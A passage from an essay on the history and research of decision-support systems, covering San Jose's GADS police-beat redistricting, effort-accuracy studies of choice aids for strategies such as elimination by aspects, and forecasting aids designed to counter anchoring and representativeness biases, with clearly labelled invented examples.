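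GADS did this in a step called extraction. It took files of events with coordinates, a map of zones and the user's selection, and produced a table of totals for each zone. *Criminal Justice Demonstrations* (1975), Santa Clara County's final report on a federally funded project that put GADS into several local agencies, describes the data for San Jose's beats. Staff collected 12,500 calls from 30 days spread across 1972, with a representative mix of weekends, holidays and seasons. For each zone, the officers could see the number of calls, how many involved several police units, how many concerned an event still in progress, and how many minutes the calls took. They could also see these figures by four-hour period.

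The staff therefore made some value judgments before anyone had drawn a boundary. They left out the type of event because the department would treat any priority call the same way. They also timed each call from when it came in until officers had dealt with it, so a long wait for a car counted the same as a long visit by an officer.

The method depended on clean addresses. In a project at the sheriff's office, Santa Clara County staff spent more than 200 hours trying to place patrol records on the map. They could match fewer than half of the records, and the project achieved little else.

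### A session at the terminal

The following session uses invented numbers, but each step uses a function that GADS had. A sergeant wants to even out the workloads of two neighbouring beats, each with one car on duty all day. The sergeant starts by requiring that the workloads be within 100 minutes of each other and that each car have at least half the day, or 720 minutes, free for patrol.

The sergeant first asks for a map with a symbol in every zone where calls take up a lot of time, and points to a few symbols to see the figures behind them. A scatter diagram of the existing beats then shows 780 minutes of work a day in Beat 1 and 500 in Beat 2. Three zones of Beat 1 border Beat 2, and the sergeant tries moving each in turn by pointing to it on the screen, adding it to Beat 2, saving the new map and asking for the totals again.

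| Plan | Work in Beat 1 (minutes a day) | Work in Beat 2 (minutes a day) | Free time in Beat 1, 8 p.m. to midnight | Free time in Beat 2, 8 p.m. to midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing beats | 780 | 500 | 90 | 140 |
| Move Alder | 640 | 640 | 115 | 115 |
| Move Birch | 630 | 650 | 150 | 80 |
| Move Cedar | 670 | 610 | 110 | 120 |

Moving Alder makes the workloads exactly equal. But the map shows a railway between Alder and the rest of Beat 2, and the sergeant knows that the nearest crossing is a mile away, so the sergeant rejects this draft. Moving Birch is nearly as good over the whole day, but Birch has most of the area's bars. The sergeant checks the evening figures and finds that Beat 2's car would have only 80 minutes left for patrol between eight and midnight. The sergeant sets a minimum of 100. Moving Cedar leaves a gap of 60 minutes between the two workloads, which is within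 the original limit, and breaks neither of the new rules, so the sergeant keeps that plan.

### Constraints in place of weights

The sergeant is satisficing on several values at once, as Simon's officials could have done with their playground budget. But the sergeant started with only two of the four requirements and found the others by looking at drafts that met the first two and were still unacceptable.

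An optimiser could reach the same plan by giving every draft a penalty and choosing the lowest:

penalty = a·G + b·R + c·F

Here G is the gap between the workloads in minutes, R is 1 if a beat straddles the railway and 0 otherwise, and F is the number of minutes by which either car's free evening time falls short of 100. The weights a, b and c set how much each fault matters. Alder's penalty is b, Birch's is 20a + 20c and Cedar's is 60a. Cedar has the lowest penalty if b is more than 60a and c is more than 2a, so straddling the railway must be worse than a 60-minute gap in workload, and a missing minute of evening patrol must be more than twice as bad as a minute of unequal work.

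Few sergeants could have supplied those weights in advance, and this one had no reason to include a railway in the formula until Alder ended up on the wrong side of it. Even then, the sergeant only had to judge that one draft was unacceptable. Mantey and Carlson wanted city government systems to support this way of working, and wrote that such a system must help people develop their precise objectives or criteria while they work on a problem.

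The approach has a weakness that the formula does not, because what people learn about their own values depends on which drafts they happen to see. If the sergeant had tried Cedar first, it would have passed, and the sergeant would have stopped without discovering either new rule. A constraint can also be too rigid. If the only alternative to straddling the railway were a gap of 300 minutes, a sensible sergeant would probably relax the rule and then have to do some of the weighing after all.

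### The 40-beat plan

San Jose's police staff worked in teams, first at IBM's laboratory and later at a terminal in their own research office. They wanted to equalise workload while keeping a set amount of time for patrol. They first concluded that the city should go from 34 beats to 43. The city's budget then limited them to 40, so they tried again and, according to Santa Clara County, quickly found a 40-beat plan that met all their requirements. This is the project's best-documented case of a constraint that arrived partway through the search. The officers could redraw the map themselves, without having to explain a new problem to a programmer.

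The department adopted the plan. Staff then checked it against 13,677 calls from 1974, this time broken down by hour. With very few exceptions, the new beats worked as well as expected from the 1972 data, and the exceptions reflected known changes in the city. The county also judged the plan better on several measures than an earlier one the department had drawn by hand, and easier to explain to other city officials.

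These results are good, but the county had an interest in them. The centre that ran the project was trying to become self-supporting by selling its services to local agencies, and its report recommended installing GADS permanently. The county did not name the measures on which the new plan beat the manual one, and its summary does not give the number of officers or hours. The workloads were "significantly more equitable" under the new plan, which favours the redrawn boundaries. But going from 34 beats to 40 would cut the average workload per beat by 15% however the officers drew the lines.

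The county's evidence that officers discovered criteria as they worked is suggestive but thin. The county reported that people who began with firm ideas about what mattered often found that some factors were less critical than they had thought and that others needed a closer look. But it was describing its projects in general, and it did not list the factors that San Jose's officers dropped or added.

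It is also unclear how much the officers did unaided. The county said that both uniformed and civilian staff had successfully operated the system. Peter Keen, an MIT researcher who reviewed published descriptions of decision-support systems in 1980, recorded that GADS users had a "chauffeur" who acted as teacher and translator to help them get through as many solutions as possible. A chauffeur would not necessarily affect the plan, but might do so by suggesting the next draft.

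### A linear program for the same problem

In a 1980 paper on research into decision-support systems, Ralph Sprague of the University of Hawaii credits the beat plan to a master sergeant and adds, in parentheses, that a later experiment applied linear programming to the problem and got a less satisfactory solution. Linear programming is an optimising method that finds the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums.

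Sprague gives no figures and does not say who judged the plans. If the police judged the two plans by criteria that the sergeant had developed while drawing one of them, the comparison was unfair because the program had not been given those criteria. It would have been fairer to add the sergeant's constraints to the program and run it again. The program might then have found a plan with more equal workloads that the sergeant would also have accepted.

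Optimising methods have worked well on related problems. Green and Kolesar (2004), in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science*, wrote that organisations adopt published mathematical models less often than one might hope, but that such models have had a large effect on emergency services. *A Break from Tradition for the San Francisco Police* describes a system that forecasts how many patrol officers the city needs each hour and searches for the shift schedule that best meets those needs. Captains can then adjust the schedule by hand. The schedules put 25% more patrol units on duty at times of need, an increase that would otherwise have required about 200 more officers.

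An optimiser is better suited to scheduling than to designing beats. A police department can count the officers it needs at 10 p.m. and the officers it has, but much of what matters about a beat boundary is what officers know from driving across it. Even in scheduling, the formula left something out, since San Francisco's captains still needed a way to adjust the result.

### Local knowledge or habit

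An officer who rejects a draft because "that neighbourhood belongs with ours" may know something about how the streets work, or may just be used to the old beat. If the system accepts the objection in either case, it can produce a plan that repeats officers' habits but carries more authority because it came from a computer. Using call data only partly prevents this, since the time a call takes depends partly on how officers are used to handling it.

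The county observed that users changed their minds about what mattered. This is some evidence against the objection, because people who were merely defending habits would have had less reason to do so. Keen's review supports the objection, recording that GADS users in police and school systems placed different values on the variables and reached "entirely different conclusions". The plan therefore depended on who was at the terminal. That would be reasonable if the users had real differences of value to settle, but it would worry a resident whose beat changed because a different sergeant was on duty that week.

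The check on 1974 data showed that workloads stayed reasonably equal when new calls came in. It did not test whether equal workload was the right aim, or whether the officers' other reasons for rejecting drafts were sound. Researchers could learn more by giving the same data to several teams, including officers from another city, and asking each to justify its boundaries where the teams disagreed.

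Residents might also have chosen different criteria. The San José Police Department's *SJPD Announces Citywide Patrol Redistricting* (2026) describes the first full redesign of the city's patrol districts in more than 25 years, which the department again based on workload and call volume. Local News Matters reported that the plan cuts the number of districts from 16 to 12 and lets officers answer calls anywhere in their district, not just in neighbourhood beats. KTVU's *SJPD consolidates patrol districts* adds that people in outlying neighbourhoods had long complained of slow emergency responses. Those people care how long they wait for a patrol car, which the 1972 data did not separate from the time officers spent at the scene.

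### Building the system in short cycles

The officers could not state all their criteria until they saw some drafts. By 1980, researchers had concluded that managers have the same trouble telling designers what a system should do. Göran Fick and Sprague based a development method on this finding in their introduction to *Decision Support Systems: Issues and Challenges* (1980), the proceedings of a meeting at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. They argued that managers in complex situations generally don't know what they need, and that nobody else knows either because there was no comprehensive theory of how organizations decide.

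Fick and Sprague recommended that the user and the designer start with a small but critical part of the problem and build a complete system for it. The user works with this system for a fairly short time, then both evaluate it and add, change or remove functions before the next round. They can abandon the project at any round. Unlike a mock-up, the first version has to do real work. The method goes further than Stabell's call to design with the manager, because the manager leads the whole process and the analyst helps.

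This reversed the textbook advice of the time. According to Keen's summary in the same volume, developers were supposed to spend about 40% of their effort on analysis and specifications and only 10% on writing the program. With short cycles, programmers start coding as soon as they can, because users need something to react to.

Keen's evidence came from about 30 published descriptions of systems. People almost always used the systems differently from how the designers had intended, and nobody could have predicted many of the uses they valued most. The portfolio system that came out of Gerrity's method helped staff with marketing and customer relations, and a bank's financial planning system exposed irregularities in its branches. Similarly, several police departments in Santa Clara County that had set out to redraw their beats became more interested in how officers spent their time. In Mountain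 View, administrators could for the first time add up the hours officers spent on meals, training, court appearances and vehicle maintenance.

Keen explained this with three two-way relationships. Users learn from the system and find new uses for it. They tell the builder what they now want, and the builder learns how they work. The builder then changes the system, and the changes prompt more learning. If any of these links breaks, perhaps because the program is hard to modify or the builder has moved to another project, users can't use the system to try the new ways of working they come up with. Keen proposed reserving the term "decision support system" for cases where the final design has to emerge in this way. An airline reservation system may use the same technology, but the clerk has to learn the right way to operate it.

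Short cycles are practical only if changes are quick and inexpensive. GADS helped because its general functions for maps, tables and graphs were separate from the data for any one problem. Developers loaded different maps, data and procedures and, in less than a month, had a system for routing IBM's copier repairmen. Running GADS cost $15 to $25 an hour in computer time, plus about $3.50 for the terminal equipment, so another evening of drafts was affordable.

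The evidence for the method was still mostly anecdotal. Keen acknowledged that the published cases generally described successes, and he had no comparison with similar projects that began with a full specification. *Building a Decision Support System* (Keen and Gambino, 1980) followed one project in detail, a system for analysts of school finance policy, from the first meeting to a finished product. Keen and Gambino also logged users' commands. They expected beginners to use commands one at a time, then combine them into routines, and at that point ask for new ones. The system had been in use for less than six months, so they could not yet tell whether this was right.

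The method is also awkward to fund, because a manager who must show a definite saving before a project starts can't easily do so when users will discover the main benefits later. Fick and Sprague reported another risk, that people could focus so much on the task a system supports that they neglect other tasks. A police department might improve its workload maps many times before anyone asked for a map of how long residents wait.

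## Choice aids and the effort their users save

The managers at Westinghouse tried more production plans once a computer did the arithmetic, and San Jose's police officers could redraw their beats for a few dollars. But by 1992, studies of decision quality had not supported the broader assumption, shared by most writers on decision-support systems, that people who get more processing power will analyse their problems in more depth and so make better decisions. *The Use of Information in Decision-Making* (Todd and Benbasat, 1992) summarised this assumption.

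Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat, information systems researchers at Canadian universities, thought it might be wrong to assume that users want to put the effort they save into making better decisions. Someone who gets a calculator can use the time saved to do more sums or to finish work earlier. Even the Westinghouse case partly fits the second possibility, since the managers' meetings became much shorter and nobody measured whether their plans improved.

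### Four ways to choose a bus company

Todd and Benbasat predicted what users would do from the effort-accuracy account of three American decision researchers, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson. In this account, people know several strategies for making a choice and pick one by weighing the mental effort it takes against the accuracy they expect from it. Simon made limited calculation part of bounded rationality, and in the effort-accuracy account people can partly manage the effort that calculation takes.

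Suppose a school district has to choose one of five bus companies, and its transport officer has scored each from 0 to 10 on four attributes. (The numbers are invented, and a higher score for price means a lower price.) Each attribute has a weight for how much it matters and a cutoff, which is the lowest score the officer would accept.

| | Safety | Punctuality | Price | Vehicles | Weighted total |
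|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Cutoff | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | |
| Company A | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 63 |
| Company B | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 65 |
| Company C | 6 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 77 |
| Company D | 9 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 74 |
| Company E | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 57 |

Under the *weighted additive* strategy, the officer multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results for each company and picks the one with the highest total, which is C with 77. Researchers usually treat this as the normative standard for such choices. By hand, it takes 20 readings of scores, 20 multiplications, 15 additions and 4 comparisons of totals, or 59 steps without counting the reading of the weights.

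The *additive difference* strategy compares two companies at a time. A is 3 points behind B on safety, 3 ahead on punctuality, level on price and 1 ahead on vehicles. Multiplied by the weights, the differences add up to −12 + 9 + 0 + 1 = −2, so B survives and is compared with C next. The final choice here is the same as under weighted adding, but it takes about 80 steps if the officer rereads the survivor's scores each time. People can also stop comparing early. In a model that Bockenholt and colleagues describe, the decision-maker sets a critical value for the evidence, and may need only a few attributes to reach a low value but most or all of them to reach a high one.

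The *conjunctive* strategy is Simon's satisficing with a separate aspiration level, or cutoff, for each attribute. The officer checks the companies in turn, drops a company as soon as one of its scores falls below the cutoff for that attribute, and stops at the first company that meets every cutoff. A fails on safety, B on punctuality and C on safety, but D passes. This takes 8 readings and 8 comparisons, or 16 steps, and the officer never looks at E.

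*Elimination by aspects*, which the psychologist Amos Tversky described in 1972, applies one cutoff at a time to all the remaining companies, starting with the most important attribute. Applying the safety cutoff takes five readings and five comparisons and leaves B and D. Applying the punctuality cutoff takes two more readings and two more comparisons and removes B, so the officer chooses D after 14 steps.

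D's total is 74, compared with an average of 67.2 for a company picked at random. Elimination therefore achieves 69% of the improvement that weighted adding offers over a random pick, in less than a quarter of the steps, so an officer who uses it isn't obviously being lazy. Johnson and Payne (1985) made such comparisons in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* by simulating strategies for risky choices on a computer. Some simple strategies came close to normative accuracy with much less effort, though the results depended heavily on the task.

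A step count is useful only if it predicts how hard people find a choice. In *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988) tested this with seven adults, who each made 20 hiring decisions with each of six prescribed strategies. The scores were in closed boxes on a computer screen, and a box opened only if the participant pointed to it in the order the strategy required. With five candidates and four attributes, weighted adding took an average of 86.7 seconds and elimination by aspects took 36.4. Participants rated the effort at 10.29 and 6.22, respectively, on a combined scale from 0 to 20.

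Their count also includes looking up weights and cutoffs and crossing out what is finished with, which would bring the bus example to 79 steps for weighted adding and 33 for elimination. The researchers estimated that a multiplication takes 2.23 seconds, reading a value 1.19 and an addition 0.84. When they allowed for these differences, their model explained 84% of the variance in response times, compared with 75% for a model that counted only the values people read.

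Participants had to follow instructions, so this experiment measured the effort each strategy took, not which one they would choose. Bettman and colleagues added a final session in which participants could choose their own strategy. The three for whom arithmetic was relatively slow searched the table more unevenly than the other four, as expected if they were using shortcuts. With seven participants, this is only a hint, but the same researchers had found elsewhere that people changed strategy when the options changed or time was short.

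### When a computer does the adding

If the transport officer has a program that computes weighted sums, the officer types four weights, enters one command and reads the name at the top of the list, which takes 6 steps. Elimination by hand still takes 14, so the weighted sum, which is the more thorough strategy, has become the easier one.

But if the program can also remove every company below a cutoff, elimination takes 5 steps (setting two cutoffs, giving two commands and reading the remaining name) and again requires less effort. An aid that makes every strategy easier may therefore leave people using a shortcut.

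These counts treat typing a 4 for safety as one step. Deciding that safety matters exactly twice as much as price may take far longer, and a computer can't easily take over that work. Bettman and colleagues gave their participants the weights and cutoffs, which removed this difficulty from the experiment.

In his doctoral thesis, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, Todd (1988) tested what people do when they can choose their own strategy. In three experiments, he recorded people thinking aloud as they chose, so that he could work out their strategies. In the first experiment, people chose among five or ten options, and some of them had a decision aid. Those with the aid used different strategies from those without it but did not process significantly more information.

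The second experiment, with ten or twenty options, gave the same result more strongly. Almost everyone with the aid used elimination by aspects, while people without it used a conjunctive strategy. The bus example suggests why. The two strategies take nearly the same work by hand, 14 steps and 16, but a command that applies a cutoff to every option at once makes elimination much easier and helps little when someone examines one option at a time.

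These results could mean that people wanted to save effort, or that the aid gave too little help with additive strategies for anyone to bother with them. For the third experiment, Todd altered the aid to give more help with additive difference and less with elimination. He found some evidence that people would use an additive strategy once it became easy enough. People also adapted to changes in the effort that a particular form of elimination required.

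In *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids*, the journal version of this work, Todd and Benbasat (1991) called the assumption that people use decision-support systems only to improve their decisions "open to question". A system's features change how much effort each strategy takes, which influences the strategy people use. This effort includes doing arithmetic, remembering intermediate results and keeping track of which options are still under consideration.

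The finding that aided users processed no more information needs some care, because an experiment can miss a modest difference. Two further laboratory experiments, in Todd and Benbasat's *An experimental investigation of the relationship between decision makers, decision aids* (1993), measured information use more directly and again found no increase in the total. The aid handled 25% to 40% of it, so users processed correspondingly less themselves. The aid had a larger effect when users had more options to choose from.

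In principle, an aid could do most for thoroughness on large problems. With 30 options and four attributes, weighted adding by hand takes 359 steps. In *The influence of decision aids on choice strategies* (Todd and Benbasat, 1994), 32 people each chose twice from 30 apartments, using aids that gave different amounts of help with two strategies, elimination and additive difference. Help with elimination led people to use more elimination steps. People used more of the steps peculiar to additive difference only when they had help with that strategy and none with elimination. So adding a good tool for weighing may not be enough to get users to weigh everything, because an equally good tool for eliminating options can cancel its effect.

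### Restricting users and guiding them

Mark Silver had been working out how designers could use such effects on purpose. A decision-support system adds to what a manager can do, but Silver (1988), in *User Prescriptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, pointed out that it also limits managers who rely on it to some of the possible ways of deciding. This limit is the system's restrictiveness. The bus program is very restrictive if it can only compute weighted sums, and less so if the officer can also apply cutoffs or compare pairs.

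Decisional guidance is the way a system steers its users among the strategies it allows. It can be suggestive, such as a message recommending that users rank the companies by total, or informative, such as a note that the safety cutoff has removed the company with the highest total. *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support* (Silver, 1991) stressed that guidance can affect users whether or not the designer intended it to. For example, a designer who puts the elimination button at the top of the screen because there was room for it may be guiding users toward elimination.

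How to influence users' decisions depends on what the designer is trying to do. Silver (1990), in *Decision Support Systems: Directed and Nondirected Change*, distinguished designers who want users to decide in a particular way from those who leave that open. Gerrity fits the first group because he hoped portfolio managers would come to think about whole portfolios, while the builders of San Jose's mapping system fit the second because they wanted officers to work out their own criteria. Silver used restrictiveness and guidance to set out four strategies for directed change and five for nondirected change.

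Removing the elimination feature may not make the transport officer weigh everything, because the officer can still eliminate companies on paper or stop using the program. People may also respond to a restriction in ways that defeat its purpose. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* reports an experiment on demand forecasting in which this happened. Participants could adjust a computer's forecasts for products with occasional sales promotions. One version of the system blocked small adjustments, which tend to waste effort and may reduce accuracy. Another advised people to adjust the forecast when there was a promotion and otherwise leave it alone.

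Neither blocking small changes nor advising users made the forecasts more accurate. Blocking prevented some unnecessary changes, but it also discouraged useful ones and led people to make others too large. Users often ignored the advice and, to the researchers' surprise, found it less acceptable than the restriction. *On the effectiveness of decisional guidance* reports better results for guidance. In its two experiments, with 282 participants in all, computer support improved performance on the simpler of the two tasks. Restriction and guidance clearly affect behaviour, but a designer can't assume that the effect will be the intended one.

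Todd and Benbasat (1999), in *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection*, combined Silver's two levers with the effort-accuracy account and added financial incentives. They still explained a system's effect on behaviour by its effect on effort. Paying for accuracy is a natural way to test this explanation, because it should make a laborious strategy more worthwhile even if the aid stays the same. The test isn't decisive, because in experiments on many kinds of task, higher pay most often leaves average performance unchanged. It helps mainly where trying harder produces better answers, which is unlikely if the user, like the transport officer, doesn't know how to set weights.

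### Users who also want a good answer

Todd and Benbasat expected that when a system supports both a normative strategy and a shortcut, people would prefer the normative strategy only if it took no more effort. Taylor, in *Perceived Effort Saved's Influence on Perceptions of Effort and Accuracy*, objects that this makes accuracy little more than a tie-breaker, whereas Payne, Bettman and Johnson held that people trade accuracy against effort.

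With the bus program that supports both strategies, elimination takes 5 steps and weighted adding takes 6. An officer who cares only about effort will choose elimination. One who also cares about the quality of the choice will almost certainly use weighted adding, because one more step brings the remaining 31% of the possible improvement. By hand, the same improvement takes 45 extra steps, so that officer might reasonably choose elimination instead.

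In *The joint effects of effort and quality on decision strategy choice*, Chu and Spires (2000) argued that making a strategy easier is not enough to get people to switch to it, because they also consider how good a decision it will produce. They held that this is true even if the aid doesn't change the quality of any strategy. They supported their model with new experiments and re-examined earlier results. According to Taylor, the model fitted Todd and Benbasat's 1994 data better than the original model had. Chu and Spires also denied that users treat quality only as a minimum standard to meet, as a satisficer would.

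Other experiments support the same conclusion. Taylor cites a 1989 experiment by Jarvenpaa in which people chose restaurant sites from graphs. When the graphs' layout did not suit the task, they took longer but stayed acceptably accurate. If they had cared only about effort, they could have followed the layout and accepted a worse answer.

Taylor also criticizes how Todd and Benbasat measured accuracy. They asked people to pick an apartment as if for themselves, then compared each choice with the apartment that had the highest weighted sum. But a cutoff may express exactly what someone wants. If the transport officer thinks no price can make up for a safety score of 6, then D is the right company and the weighted total is the wrong standard. Wright found in 1975 that people considered a conjunctive strategy more likely than the alternatives to find the best option. Some of Todd and Benbasat's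 participants may therefore have thought they were choosing well while saving effort.

This is a good reason to distrust conclusions about decision quality drawn from these experiments, but it is a weaker objection to the finding that people adapt to the aid. Participants' strategies depended on which commands the experimenter had given them, although their ideas about what makes a good apartment presumably did not. Overall, the evidence fits users who give effort a lot of weight but also care about quality better than it fits users who minimise effort whatever the result.

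In Taylor's own experiment, 72 students used the same decision tool, but a feedback message gave some of them a stronger impression of how much work it had saved. How much effort students thought they had saved explained 15.1% of the variance in how accurate they thought the tool was. How much effort they thought they had put in did not significantly affect whether they intended to use it. Taylor recommends that designers make the saving more noticeable, which might encourage people to use a good tool but could also make them trust a poor one.

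People don't always want a choice to be easy. Columbia Business School's *Study reveals how decision makers complicate choice* describes experiments in which people made a decision more laborious than necessary. The researchers propose that people expect a big decision to take a certain amount of effort and add some if it seems too easy. *No Pain No Gain*, a dissertation on online shopping, suggests that designers can usefully reduce how much information people have to deal with, but that reducing their involvement in the decision may not help.

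### From apartments to public contracts

Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks, many of them with students, which differ from a manager's decisions in several ways. For example, participants don't have to defend their choice of an imaginary apartment, while the transport officer may have to explain the bus contract to parents, a school board and the four companies that lost. Bettman and colleagues mention ease of justification, the risk of error and the wish to avoid conflict as other reasons for choosing a strategy. "We excluded every company that scored below 7 on safety" is easier to explain at a public meeting than a total of 77 against 74. However, the district's purchasing rules may require a weighted score, which would leave the officer no choice of strategy.

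Experimenters also usually give their participants a complete list of options. At Westinghouse, the managers had to come up with the plans themselves, and they used some of the effort they saved to try more of them. This is consistent with the effort-accuracy account, because the computer had reduced the effort needed to examine each additional plan. But we can't tell from a laboratory result about comparing 30 known apartments whether managers with a good system will look for options beyond those they already have.

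In *User Behavior and Decision Making*, Parkes and Davern (2008) compared 135 novices and experienced practitioners and found that the effects of informative and suggestive guidance on users' perceptions of the system and confidence in their decisions also depended on expertise. Guidance tested only on students may therefore work differently in an office. In *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*, Parkes studied 122 people working on an insolvency decision and identified both producing a recommendation with the system and deciding whether to use it as points where decision quality could improve.

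Managers probably adapt to an aid as students do, since they are short of time and have more reason to save effort. It is much less certain whether they would use the same strategies or whether the effects would be the same size. Researchers could test this by changing which commands are easiest in a system that managers already use, then logging what the managers do over several months.

Experiments on choice aids would also need to measure the time users save. If a district's transport officer uses an aid to pick a bus company in ten minutes instead of an hour, and the choice is no better than before, an experiment that scores only the choice will show no benefit. The district still gains 50 minutes of the officer's time, which could go to a problem whose options no one has yet set out in a table.

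## Forecasting aids designed around judgment biases

Forecasters have to come up with the numbers themselves, unlike the transport officer choosing a bus company, who already had a score for every company and only had to combine them. A loan officer must estimate how reliably an applicant will repay, and a grocery buyer must guess how many jars a promotion will sell. Around 1970, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who also described elimination by aspects, began studying how people make such estimates. They found that people often use heuristics, rules of thumb that draw on only part of the available information, and that each heuristic leads to predictable kinds of error. Designers can therefore try to build systems that counter these errors.

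### Three heuristics and their errors

Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how much it resembles a typical case. In an experiment published in 1973, Kahneman and Tversky gave people short descriptions supposedly drawn from a set of 100 engineers and lawyers. They told one group that 70 of the 100 were engineers, and another group that 30 were. One description was of "Dick", a capable and motivated married man whose colleagues liked him. The psychologists had written it to reveal nothing about his profession, so the chance that he was an engineer was 70% for the first group and 30% for the second. Both groups put it at about 50%. People used the proportions correctly when they had no description, but even an uninformative description led them to ignore the proportions.

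Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman read people lists of names. One list, for example, had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. When asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

The best-known anchoring experiment used a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain all of it.

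A bias is a systematic departure from a stated normative standard. A loan officer whose forecasts are too high as often as they are too low may be very inaccurate, but has no bias toward high or low forecasts. The standard in the Dick example is probability theory, while in the wheel example it is that an irrelevant number should not affect the answer. The experimenters could therefore show a bias in the wheel example without knowing how many African countries there were. One person's answer would not have been enough to show it, because that person might have had good reasons for saying 45%.

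People can also dispute the standard for what counts as a bias. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has criticised the idea of bias broadly. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, defends anchoring in particular, on grounds similar to Simon's. Someone who adjusts an estimate step by step has to stop somewhere, because thinking takes time. A designer may accept this defence and still want to counter the error, since a computer can often make the extra adjustment in almost no time.

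### Matching a borrower to a past case

Hoch and Schkade (1996), in *A Psychological Approach to Decision Support Systems*, complained that designers had focused on the latest technology and paid little attention to whether it suited the way people think. Hoch and Schkade wanted systems that drew on decision-makers' strengths and compensated for their weaknesses. In their study of credit forecasting, people often searched their experience for a similar situation and then adjusted its outcome slightly. This combines two of the heuristics, because people choose the past case by its resemblance to the current one and then anchor their forecast on its outcome.

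An obvious aid for such people is a computerised database that finds similar cases. It supports a strategy they already like and, by Todd and Benbasat's effort-accuracy reasoning, should make them use that strategy more. But in Hoch and Schkade's theoretical model, the strategy does reasonably well in highly predictable environments and quite poorly in less predictable ones.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a bank scores each borrower's repayment after a few years, and the scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 20. Part of a borrower's score follows from facts on the application form, such as income and existing debts. The rest is luck, such as an illness or a lost job. Let R² be the share of the variance in scores that the form explains.

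Now suppose the database finds a past borrower whose form was identical. That borrower's score includes a share of luck that the new applicant will not repeat, and the new applicant will have some luck as well. If the two are independent, the variance of the forecast error is

2 × (1 − R²) × 20²

If a formula correctly calculates what the form implies, its only error comes from the new applicant's luck, so its error variance is half as large. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in points.

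| Forecast | Predictable setting (R² = 0.9) | Less predictable setting (R² = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the average, 60 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Copy one past borrower with the same form | 8.9 | 23.7 |
| Average ten such borrowers | 6.6 | 17.5 |
| Use the formula | 6.3 | 16.7 |

Copying one matching case is a sensible shortcut in the predictable setting, but in the less predictable one it produces worse forecasts than ignoring the application form. This happens whenever R² is below one half. A database can therefore make forecasts worse if it leads a loan officer to copy the closest match when the officer would otherwise have stayed nearer the average.

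Making only small adjustments also causes much larger errors in the less predictable setting. If the matching borrower scored 90, the best forecast from that case alone is 60 + R² × 30. This gives 87 in the predictable setting, where an adjustment of three points is enough. In the less predictable setting it gives 69, and few people who have just found an apparently perfect match will move 21 points away from it.

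Hoch and Schkade's experiment confirmed their predictions about the two environments. It also showed that people forecast significantly better with a simple linear model combined with a database of past cases. A linear model is a weighted sum, like the one for the bus companies, and its weights can come from past outcomes. The combination makes sense because the model summarises what happened to many borrowers, which a single case can't do, while the cases let a loan officer look into something unusual about an application. The table makes both aids look better than they would in practice, since real databases rarely contain an exact match and real formulas have imperfect weights.

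The problem also arises in marketing. *Marketing Decision Making and Decision Support* (Van Bruggen and Wierenga, 2009) lists reasoning by analogy among the four main ways in which marketing managers solve problems. It also reports that companies use their systems extensively to look up what happened, but much less for more advanced functions such as working out why it happened or what would happen under another plan. Someone who looks up the last promotion of a similar product has only one comparable case, like a lender with one matching borrower.

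A designer can also improve the matching. Marvin Cohen, in a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), recommends that aids support better variants of the strategies their users prefer. Green and Armstrong (2017), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, describe a procedure that fits this advice but needs no computer. Experts list as many analogies as they can, rate how similar each one is to the present situation, and say which possible outcome it points to. An administrator then derives the forecast from their answers. For eight conflicts whose outcomes were hard to predict, unaided experts' forecasts were right 32% of the time, and forecasts from the procedure were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

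### Finding out which bias a client has

In an action-research study published in 2006, David Arnott of Monash University in Australia developed a whole system around the biases he expected in a client's decision. Action researchers help to solve a real problem and study their own attempt. The approach adds to Stabell's diagnosis of why managers do not already decide as they should, because bias is one possible reason. It also gives an analyst something definite to look for in each short cycle of development. One client can show that the method is workable, but not whether the client would have done worse with an ordinary system, because nobody can rerun the same decision.

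A larger difficulty is that some biases are opposites. The experiment with Dick suggests that people give too much weight to a description. But researchers have also documented conservatism, the tendency to revise an opinion too little in response to new evidence. *Designing Information for Remediating Cognitive Biases in Decision-Making* (2015) reports a test of two ways to counter it. A system that pulls forecasts toward the average would improve the forecasts of a loan officer who gives application forms too much weight and worsen those of one who gives them too little.

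The designer therefore has to measure the error before correcting it. Davern, Mantena and Stohr (2008), in *Diagnosing decision quality*, developed a method for finding systematic errors specific to a setting in the field. They illustrated it with hotel revenue management, in which managers adjust prices and room allocations to expected demand. They noted that managers give important cues the wrong weight and learn slowly because feedback arrives late. For example, if a conference in town typically brings in 40 extra bookings and a manager keeps adding only 15 to the forecast, the manager needs to see that gap, which a general lecture on bias would not reveal.

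### Ways to counter a bias

Warning users about a bias is the simplest remedy, and it seems to be one of the weakest. *Countering the Anchoring and Adjustment Bias with Decision Support Systems* (George and Duffy, 1996) examined whether software could reduce anchoring. In a fuller study with Manju Ahuja (2000), George and Duffy had people value a house using a system that warned them when they stayed close to the asking price, but the price still influenced their estimates. Users who see such a warning learn that they may be too close to a number, but they still have to work out how far to move from it.

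Training with feedback has done better. *Debiasing Decisions* reports experiments in which people received a single training session, either a computer game or a video, on six biases that matter in intelligence analysis, including anchoring and errors due to representativeness. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, while the videos reduced it by about 19% both times. The games gave players practice and personal feedback, which probably explains their larger immediate effect.

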